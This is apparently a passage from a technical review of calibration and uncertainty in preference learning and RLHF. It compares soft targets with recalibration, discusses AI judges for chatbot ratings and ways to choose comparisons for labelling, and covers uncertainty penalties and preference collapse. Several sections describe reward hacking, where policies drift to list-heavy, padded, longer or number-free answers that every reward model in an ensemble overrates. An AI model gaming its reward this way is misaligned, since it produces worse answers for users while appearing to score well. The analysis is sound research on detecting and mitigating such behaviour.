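They also tried two forms of recalibration. One was temperature scaling. The other was a map with 12 parameters,

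$$q=\mathrm{softmax}(W\log p+b),$$

where $p$ lists the model's three probabilities, $W$ is a three-by-three matrix and $b$ is a list of three offsets. This map can learn how people tend to disagree. For example, when the majority calls a comment mild, 96% of the dissenting workers call it moderate, so the map can move probability from "severe" to "moderate" whenever the model predicts "mild".

The table gives Brier scores against the vote shares. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because each share comes from only five votes. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement, from 0.294 to 0.069, each method achieves.

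| Training targets | Recalibration | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 0.294 | 0% |
| Hard | Temperature, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Hard | 12-parameter map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Hard | Temperature, fitted to vote shares | 0.161 | 59% |
| Soft | None | 0.155 | 62% |
| Hard | 12-parameter map, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
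| Soft | 12-parameter map, fitted to vote shares | 0.137 | 70% |

When both models are recalibrated with the 12-parameter map, soft targets improve the score by only 0.007, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.010. Without recalibration, the gap is much larger, with soft targets scoring 0.155 and hard targets 0.294 (lower is better). But the hard-target model with the map beats the soft-target model without it. The small advantage that remains after recalibration is probably real, because it appeared with all five random seeds and persisted when the researchers hid one vote per comment from training and recalibration and tested the models on that vote. On the 487 severe comments, soft targets had no clear benefit.

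A much cruder method did about as well as soft targets without recalibration. It used only the hard-target model's top prediction and looked up how workers typically divide on comments with that prediction, which gave a Brier score of 0.154. So most of the improvement seems to come from learning how people divide on each severity level in general, as it did with the category averages for CIFAR-10. Neither kind of target taught a model much about which comments divide people. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the workers' disagreement was about 0.12 for the soft-target model and for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. (Five votes measure disagreement poorly, so the true correlation is probably higher.)

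Recalibration also worked on a model that had not been trained on this task. Bisharat and colleagues gave the workers' instructions to Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose language model. It scored 0.342 before they applied the recalibration map and 0.149 after.

All the models did worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments with a three-to-two split. Bisharat and colleagues explain that models trained on soft targets rarely predict near-certainty. Small samples also explain part of the pattern. If 70% of all workers would call a comment mild and the rest would call it moderate, five workers will all say "mild" 17% of the time. A perfect model that predicts 70% then gets a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.02 if three say "mild" and two say "moderate".

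The researchers repeated the experiment on EPIC, where people judged whether texts were ironic, and on ConvAbuse, where they rated abuse on five levels. The table shows the share of the gap closed as they added each step.

| Dataset | Temperature, fitted to majority labels | Map, fitted to vote shares | Map and soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
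| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

On the two new datasets, the 12-parameter map was no better than a single temperature, and soft targets again added a few points over the best recalibrated model. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that recalibration achieves most of the possible improvement, which is true relative to the other methods they tried. On ConvAbuse, however, no method closed even a third of the gap, so a better model of the text might help more than either recalibration or soft targets.

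### Why another study found temperature scaling inadequate

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Dogah fitted two temperatures to each model, one to majority labels and one to vote shares, and measured the Brier score against vote shares. The temperature fitted to vote shares did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, three with CIFAR-10 images and six with ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged how two sentences are related. For BERT-large, the score was 0.318 with majority labels and 0.265 with vote shares. The average difference was 0.079 for sentences but only 0.003 for images, where people mostly agree. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve instead of a single temperature, gave similar results.

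Both of Dogah's temperatures recalibrate a model trained on hard targets. The study trained no model on soft targets, so it shows which labels to use for recalibration but not whether to retrain. Recalibration worked in both Dogah's study and Bisharat and colleagues' study, and it worked better with people's actual votes than with majority labels. In the latter study, the Brier score fell from 0.182 to 0.161 when the temperature was fitted to vote shares instead of majority labels.

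Dogah's figures for sentences probably also overstate the harm done by majority labels. Dogah fitted the vote-share temperature to half of ChaosNLI, which contains unusually ambiguous examples, and tested both temperatures on the other half, but fitted the majority-label temperature to a separate validation set. The vote-share temperature therefore also had the advantage of being fitted to examples about as difficult as the test examples. In five of the six tests on sentences, it had a lower calibration error even when measured against majority labels, which is hard to explain by the type of label alone.

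Fitting the map to actual votes need not require several votes per comment. Bisharat and colleagues got the same Brier score with one vote per comment as with all five, because the map has only 12 parameters to estimate from thousands of comments. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' result for temperature scaling.

### Softened verdicts and chatbot ratings

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tried to predict the human ratings of 55 chatbots using verdicts from AI judges. The human ratings come from LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two chatbots. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

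Eight AI judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of answers on six criteria, from 1 to 10. The usual method records only which answer got the higher average score. Soft-Elo, the method that Kargi and Salinas propose, uses the score difference $s$ to produce a soft target,

$$\sigma(\beta s),$$

and fits the Bradley–Terry model to these targets. Here $\beta$ is the inverse of a temperature. The researchers fitted it to human votes for each judge, leaving out votes on the chatbot whose rating they wanted to predict.

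Soft-Elo reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points. But it barely changed the order of the chatbots, and the rank correlation with the human ratings changed by 0.012 or less for every judge. Soft-Elo therefore gives a better estimate of how far apart two chatbots' ratings are, but it is no better at identifying which one people prefer.

The improvement comes from correcting a stretched scale. Suppose people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points. If an AI judge favours the same chatbot in 70% of its verdicts, the lead becomes 147 points. Replacing every verdict with a soft target of 75% for the winner gives an average target of

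$$0.7\times0.75+0.3\times0.25=0.60,$$

which restores the human lead.

Kargi and Salinas tested treating narrow and decisive verdicts alike, as this example does. When they gave every winner a 75% target, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for Soft-Elo. They chose 75% after seeing the results, which favours the constant target, and a developer could not choose it that way for a new chatbot without human votes. Still, the test suggests that most of the benefit comes from shrinking the scale by the right amount, as temperature scaling does, and little from knowing which verdicts were close.

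Soft targets from AI judges don't help much unless they are calibrated to human votes. The average error was 43.7 points when the researchers used the eight judges' vote shares as targets, and 15.9 points when they averaged the judges' calibrated probabilities.

Shrinking can also lower the error while hiding a loss of information. On ComparIA, a French collection of votes, the score differences of two Qwen judges were weak predictors of what people preferred, so the fitted $\beta$ was very small and the soft targets were all close to 50%. For one of these judges, the average error fell from 83 to 48 points, but the rank correlation with human ratings also fell, from 0.85 to 0.66.

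### Tests on preference pairs

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test on pairs in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained two small language models to predict how votes between two answers would split, using about 50,000 votes for each method. One method used soft targets from ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs, and the other used a single vote on each of 50,000 pairs, with reinforcement learning that rewarded a good Brier score. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted rate for A, which is half the two-option Brier score.

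| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Untrained judge with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Training on soft targets | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Training on single votes | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Temperature scaling, which fits one number, beat soft targets on Gemma and nearly matched them on Qwen. Training on single votes did best on both models, but it also used ten times as many pairs and a different training algorithm. The algorithm may matter a great deal, because the soft-target method trains the judge to write a percentage as text, and its loss doesn't reward a near miss such as 60% when the target is 70%.

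The comparison also lacks a judge trained on majority labels and then recalibrated. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that answered as different personas, so they may not divide the way people's votes do. Halpern and colleagues trained reward models on human vote shares, using a squared-error loss, but they aimed to reproduce the shares rather than to compare training targets.

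The table sorts the evidence by the kind of judgment involved.

| Study | Task | Kind of judgment | Source of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Naming the object in a photograph | Classification | People |
| *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* | Reading digits | Classification | People |
| Bisharat and colleagues | Rating cyberbullying, irony and abuse | Subjective classification | People |
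| Dogah | Naming objects and relating sentences | Classification | People |
| Kargi and Salinas | Comparing chatbot answers | Preference | AI judges, calibrated to people |
| Li and colleagues | Comparing chatbot answers | Preference | A language model with personas |

People can reasonably disagree about how severe an insult is, just as they can about which of two answers is better. Rating insults is therefore closer to judging preferences than reading digits is, so the finding that recalibration removes most of the overconfidence will probably carry over to preferences. Two differences between the tasks suggest that soft targets may help even less with preferences.

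The hard targets in the classification studies were mostly official or majority labels, which discard disagreement among annotators. Many preference datasets contain single votes instead. Unless the model memorises them, these votes should work about as well as soft targets, as single randomly sampled labels did on CIFAR-10.

Second, the 12-parameter map's advantage on cyberbullying does not carry over to pairs of answers. Reversing the order of two answers should reverse the prediction. A map of this type that meets that condition has only one free parameter and is equivalent to temperature scaling.

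Reward models also pose problems that a fixed classification task doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward score can correspond to different levels of quality for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, so a single calibration map can't be right for both. Scores also drift as reinforcement learning changes the policy, which makes a map fitted earlier unreliable. A developer could fit a separate temperature for each type of prompt and refit them with new votes during training. Soft targets might teach a reward model the differences between prompts, but they wouldn't prevent the drift, because they too are based on votes about an earlier policy's answers.

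## Are the uncertainty estimates reliable enough to act on?

A developer can use a reward model's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to ask people about, or to keep a policy away from answers whose scores may be wrong. The estimates seem good enough to reduce the number of labels needed in some settings, although the recent evidence comes mostly from simulated annotators. They protect a policy only partly, because reward models often share errors, and when they agree on a wrong score, the estimated uncertainty is low.

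### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ*, a study from ETH Zurich, compared four of the methods described earlier: an ensemble of 20 small networks on a shared embedding, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and the Laplace approximation for a linear head. The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They used three training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known winners.

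The linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The linear head and the small networks leave the language model fixed, so they depend on the features it already extracts. Both did much better when built on a Skywork model. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models.

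The study ranks methods with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, with "confident" again meaning that the two answers' score ranges don't overlap. If $T$ predictions are right and $F$ are wrong, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ of these are confident, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

A model that is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and is confident on 500 of those and on 50 of the 200 it gets wrong, scores 0.46. A model with the same accuracy scores 0.40 if it is always confident and zero if it is never confident. The researchers chose the weight of 0.2, and this choice affects the ranking. With a weight of 1, the always-confident model would score higher than the first model, 0.60 to 0.45.

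Calibration error typically stayed below 0.1 for all four methods. But the smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, where low error is easy to achieve. The researchers had also favoured settings with low calibration error on UltraFeedback before testing on RewardBench. The confidence bounds mostly held too, but they clearly failed for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

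The study's main limitation is that the researchers did not train a policy with any of these reward models, because they wanted to measure the uncertainty estimates without the side effects of reinforcement learning. Bounds that hold on RewardBench's fixed set of answers may fail during training, when a policy keeps producing answers that its reward model scores too highly.

### Which comparisons are worth asking about?

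The simple rule of asking about pairs with nearly equal scores, where the model can't predict which answer people will choose, wastes questions on ties. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and two of the candidate answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." People might choose either, and their choice would reveal very little about what they value. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would reveal much more.

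Expected information gain separates these cases. The developer draws many versions of the reward model from the posterior, and each version predicts a choice rate $p$ for the pair. The gain is

$$H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits and a bar means an average over the versions. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next choice, and the second is the part that comes from choice noise. The table shows the gain when the posterior contains only two versions, each equally likely.

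| Choice rates under the two versions | Prediction | Total uncertainty | Choice noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 81% and 99% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Three of these pairs have the same 50% prediction, but only one is clearly worth asking about. Asking about the pair with a 90% prediction is more useful than asking about either of the other two 50% pairs.

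*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the gain also depends on who answers. If an annotator reverses 30% of their choices at random, the gain for the last pair in the table falls from 0.53 to 0.08 bits.

A pair can have a high information gain and still not be worth asking about, because the policy would never produce either answer. Thompson sampling avoids this by concentrating on answers that could be the best. The developer draws one version of the reward model from the posterior and picks the answer with the highest score, then uses a second draw to pick an answer to compare it with. Suppose answer A has a score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, B has 0.8 with 0.6, and C has −1.0 with 0.6. If the scores vary independently, B beats A in about 38% of draws and C beats A in fewer than one in a thousand. Nearly all the questions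 will compare A with B, even though B's and C's scores are equally uncertain. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) similarly directs questions at the score differences that matter most for improving the policy.

### How many labels does this save?

In an early study, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing comparisons by an ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to the model's errors, partly because all its members came from the same language model.

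Zhou and Biyik tested their Kalman-filter method, PreferenceEKF, on 12 simulated control tasks with a budget of 60 comparisons each. All five methods in the study did at least as well with questions chosen by information gain as with random questions. At least one method did worse than with random questions when questions were chosen by total uncertainty, and the same was true for disagreement between sampled models. The result for total uncertainty agrees with the table above. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out choices as well as the other methods or better, even when it asked random questions, so some of its advantage doesn't come from how it chooses questions. Policies trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well across methods.

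Cercola and colleagues' Bayesian RLHF method combines Thompson sampling with a rule that picks the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain. They tested it on a small language model, using another reward model as the annotator. With 1,400 comparisons, their reward model identified the preferred answer in 59.7% of test pairs, compared with 56.1% for random questions. With 3,500 comparisons, it was 63.5% compared with 54.9%. The method's figures are from the best of five settings, but the worst setting also beat random questions, by 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points. The larger gap, at 3,500 comparisons, comes from a single run in which random questions did worse than they had with 1,400, so it is probably partly due to chance.

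Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in the number of preference choices needed for training. For each prompt, their nine-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks picked the pair whose predicted choice rate varied most across the ensemble. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the model matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but that figure comes from extending a fitted curve well beyond their data.

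Choosing better pairs to compare accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. In this comparison, ordinary RLHF collected all its choices on answers from the starting model, while the new method updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices. Updating as choices arrived helped considerably even when the pairs were random. The comparison also used a simulated annotator, a larger reward model whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and used the same simulation to judge the final policies. Real annotators would make other kinds of errors.

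Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the most uncertain pairs of answers can be poor training data. They collected answers from 30 language models, used various methods to choose one pair per prompt, and had a language model judge each pair. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

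| How the researchers chose pairs | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Thompson sampling, two likely winners | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Thompson sampling, likely winner against likely loser | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing random ones for the reward model and clearly worse for the policy. Ordinary Thompson sampling found good answers but paired them with other good answers, and DPO learned little from such small differences. With pairs chosen for a large gap in quality, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones.

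The best policy came from the method in the last row of the table, pairing a large model's answer with a small model's, which requires no uncertainty estimate and no judge. The estimates were more useful for the reward model, where the large-against-small rule did badly. The advantage of wide gaps may depend on the training method, because random pairs did much better with IPO than with DPO once there were enough of them. The benchmarks measure how well a model ranks answers or performs tasks, not calibration, and a developer who wants calibrated probabilities still needs pairs that are close calls.

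### Discounting uncertain rewards

A policy that searches for high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates. If a policy generates 16 equally good answers, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 on average. Reinforcement learning searches far more thoroughly, and the score rises while the quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

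The usual remedy is to replace the score with a lower bound. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The bound is

$$r_{\text{low}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,u(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated score, $u$ is its uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. In the table, answer A has a score of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.3, B has 2.6 and 1.2, and C, a bland but safe answer, has 1.3 and 0.05.

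| $\lambda$ | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Lower bound for C | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 1.30 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 1.28 | B |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.25 | A |
| 3 | 1.10 | −1.00 | 1.15 | C |

Some researchers subtract a multiple of the variance instead, or use the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula,

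$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible scores for an answer and $\beta$ is the weight of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the reference policy. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the plain average, and as it shrinks, the result approaches the worst case. If the plausible scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $u$, the formula gives exactly

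$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{u^2}{2\beta}.$$

An uncertainty of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.125 when $\beta=1$ and by 1.25 when $\beta=0.1$. The larger reduction is more than enough to reverse most close comparisons.

### From the first ensemble studies to recent tests

Coste and colleagues (2023) used synthetic labels and argued that ensembles of reward models effectively prevent this kind of over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues repeated the test with human judgments and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles that did not.

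The reward models' accuracy on familiar data varied by less than about one percentage point, but two models with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 candidate answers more than half the time. In a summarization test, the largest single reward models picked summaries that beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles of five with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and ensembles with separate pretraining reached 90%.

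These three figures come from averaging the reward models' scores, with no penalty for disagreement. Subtracting the standard deviation made little further difference, so the study is better evidence for averaging several reward models than for acting on their uncertainty.

Recent papers report larger benefits, but few of their tests isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduced reward hacking by 93.6%, but in small grid worlds, which are very different from language models. Its discount covers both choice noise and uncertainty about the preference. A language model trained that way might avoid any answer that divides people, even if we know precisely how often people choose it.

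*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain scores less influence in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. It reports less reward hacking and better answers on three preference datasets. It sets its uncertainty ranges with conformal prediction, which measures the size of errors on held-out examples. The standard guarantee for such ranges holds only if new answers resemble the held-out ones, and this gradually stops being true as the policy is trained.

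The Bayesian reward model of Duan and colleagues should be harder to exploit, even without subtracting a penalty, because it discourages reliance on features such as length. With 40,000 training examples and a small Gemma model, it scored 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 65.2% for an ensemble and 64.5% for an ordinary reward model. The evidence from policies is weaker. Two experts preferred the trained policy's answers in 51% of comparisons and the starting model's in 31%, but training with any useful reward model might produce that result.

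Duan and colleagues also compared policies trained with their reward model and with five alternatives on eight benchmarks. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their policy averaged 75.0%, and the alternatives averaged 65.9% to 68.6%. Starting from another Llama model, theirs averaged 62.3% and the alternatives 62.0% to 63.9%. (These averages follow from the individual benchmark scores. The averages printed in the paper are lower for the alternatives, which makes the advantage look larger and more consistent than it was.)

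### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues found several reward hacks that their ensembles did not prevent, because all the members gave them high rewards. In the human preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of the answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models were trained on human preferences. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

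The effect of a shared error is easy to calculate. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five members reduces the error only to

$$\sqrt{0.8+\frac{0.2}{5}}=0.92,$$

and no number of members can bring it below 0.89. The members' scores differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the ensemble indicates about half the uncertainty it should. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that larger ensembles do approach the best possible policy if their members' errors are unbiased. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so halving it takes four times as many. The guarantee fails when the members share a flaw.

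Penalizing uncertainty can even make the ranking worse. Suppose a good answer has an average score of 3.1 across five ensemble members, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a padded, unhelpful answer has an average of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The good answer ranks higher on the average alone, but with $\lambda=1$ the lower bounds are 2.60 and 2.93, so the padded answer ranks higher.

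Shared errors also undermine the choice of which pairs to label. If all the ensemble members overrate lists, they predict similar choice rates for pairs that include one, so the estimated information gain is low and the developer never has those pairs labelled. Reserving some of the labelling budget for randomly chosen pairs would help to catch such errors.

One possible remedy is to make the ensemble members differ more. Pretraining them separately helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but it takes a lot of compute, and the hacks above still appeared. The models in those experiments had at most three billion parameters, and the members still learned from samples of the same text and from the same human judgments.

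Another is to measure how unusual an answer is, instead of how much the members disagree about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representation $h$ lies far from those of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. In its general form, the distance is

$$\sqrt{(h-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-v)},$$

where $v$ is a reference point and $\Sigma$ describes how the starting model's answers usually vary. If one feature normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. This could catch strange text that every ensemble member overrates. It may not catch the lists, because a single answer in list form is not unusual. The problem is that the policy writes so many of them.

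The most direct remedy is to collect new human judgments on the policy's own answers. Asghari and colleagues' method does this with simulated judgments. If the policy overuses lists, people can reject them, and the next reward model can learn from those choices. This works only if people notice the flaw, and a subtle factual error is harder to notice than an unwanted list.

### The cost of too much caution

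Penalizing uncertainty can lead to a worse choice when the uncertain answer is actually better. If B's true score in the earlier example is 2.6, setting $\lambda$ to 1 loses 0.6 and setting it to 3 loses 1.3. A new and better kind of answer will often have an uncertain score, because the reward model was trained on few like it. A strong penalty therefore tends to keep the policy close to what it already does. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score in the ensemble was generally worse than averaging, although cautious rules did slightly better with their smaller reward models.

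B's uncertainty therefore makes it a good candidate for human comparison but a poor one to reward heavily before anyone has judged it. Once people have compared it with A, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does the penalty. A developer who can't collect more judgments has to set $\lambda$ some other way. Choosing the value that gives the highest reward-model scores won't work, because that value is always zero.

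## Does a better-calibrated preference model lead to better outputs?

A developer may want to predict how often people will choose each answer, produce the answer that most people prefer, or produce answers in proportion to people's preferences. Calibration concerns the first of these goals. A policy trained with a perfectly calibrated reward model may still almost never produce an answer that 30% of people prefer. Experiments have not yet shown that better calibration alone leads to better answers, and in one study the loss function that classified preferences best on average led to clearly worse text than the alternatives.

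### From the reward to the policy

Recall that the best policy under RLHF is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty. Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

For a correctly learned 70% preference, the last factor equals $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. With a neutral reference policy, the odds of A are 7 to 3 at $\beta=1$ but about 4,800 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

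| People who choose A | Policy's share of A, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The reward model is perfectly calibrated in every row. Even $\beta=1$ gives matching proportions only if the reference policy is neutral. If the reference policy produces A 20% of the time, the trained policy produces A 37% of the time.

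Recalibrating a reward model by dividing every score by a temperature $T$ has the same effect in the formula as multiplying $\beta$ by $T$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by looking at the policy's answers can therefore get the same policy from an overconfident reward model as from a recalibrated one. This recalibration also doesn't change the result of best-of-N sampling, because the highest-scoring answer stays the same.

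Calibration matters more when the error differs between prompts. If a reward model doubles the score gaps only on coding questions, a 70% preference there becomes odds of about 23 million to 1 at $\beta=0.1$, and the policy drifts much further on code than on anything else. Neither a single value of $\beta$ nor a single temperature can correct this.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

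Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, define preference collapse as the extreme case in which a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They emphasise the reference policy's role. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, it usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. Differences in length may explain this. If each additional token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of one half, an answer 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely.

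Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximises the average of

$$r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy proportional to $e^{r}$, which produces A and B in the ratio 7 to 3. Then $r$ equals $\log\pi^*$ plus a constant, so the objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, and is largest when the two policies are identical. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty has this property, except variants that add terms that don't change the best policy.

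The plain version produced unreadable text. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step.) Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on real answers may not score nonsense low enough. Xiao and colleagues therefore reward variety only among answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

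This version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But 1.57 is still far from a match, since a policy would score that if it always produced an answer that the reward model predicts people would choose only 21% of the time. The average length of Llama's answers also rose from 108 to 254 tokens. The target was the reward model's preferences, so the result shows agreement with people only to the extent that the reward model predicts their preferences correctly.

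Matching whole answers also favors opinions that can be worded in more ways. If A has one wording and B has ten, and 70% of people prefer A to each wording of B, the matching policy gives A a weight of 7 and each wording of B a weight of 3. B's total weight is then 30, so the policy expresses A only 19% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, with weight $\alpha$ on variety and weight $\beta$ on staying likely under the reference policy. The best policy is then proportional to

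$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a 70% preference keeps its 7-to-3 odds, and the reference policy's million-to-one odds in favor of a shorter answer shrink to about 4 to 1. In the experiments, however, values of $\alpha$ between these two settings worked best, because quality fell as the policy became more varied.

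Later papers also attribute collapse to the objective itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that a collapsed policy is often the correct solution to the objective, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. The paper's method raises the rewards of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, so that the optimal policy gives all good answers equally often. This increases variety but doesn't reproduce how often people prefer each answer.

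*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, an objective that the drift penalty counteracts but does not replace. Its method divides each answer's reward by the answer's probability, so the model learns to produce answers in proportion to their rewards. To match preferences this way, a developer would have to use the Bradley–Terry worth $e^r$ as the reward instead of the score $r$.

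### Should a policy's answers be proportional?

The case for proportional output is strongest on matters of opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine asking people how best to reduce income inequality, with their choices split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four answers. With a neutral reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy would give the most popular answer over 99.99% of the time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, add that near-ties make such policies unstable and easy to manipulate. At $\beta=0.01$, raising the vote for one of two answers from 49% to 51% raises its share of the output from 2% to 98%.

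Variety can also help when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Slocum and colleagues gave models 128 attempts at difficult school maths problems, and their method solved 10% more than DPO. On easy and medium problems, DPO did best.

The main argument against proportional output is that fewer people get the answer they prefer. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, always producing A suits 70% of them, while proportional output suits only 58%. Proportional output also reproduces mistakes. If 10% of annotators choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a proportional policy gives that answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for proportional output only where there is no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise may explain why full proportionality worked less well for them, since annotators disagreed on 37% of pairs in Anthropic's data.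 On questions of opinion, a policy could also describe the main views in one answer, which would inform each reader better than a randomly chosen view.

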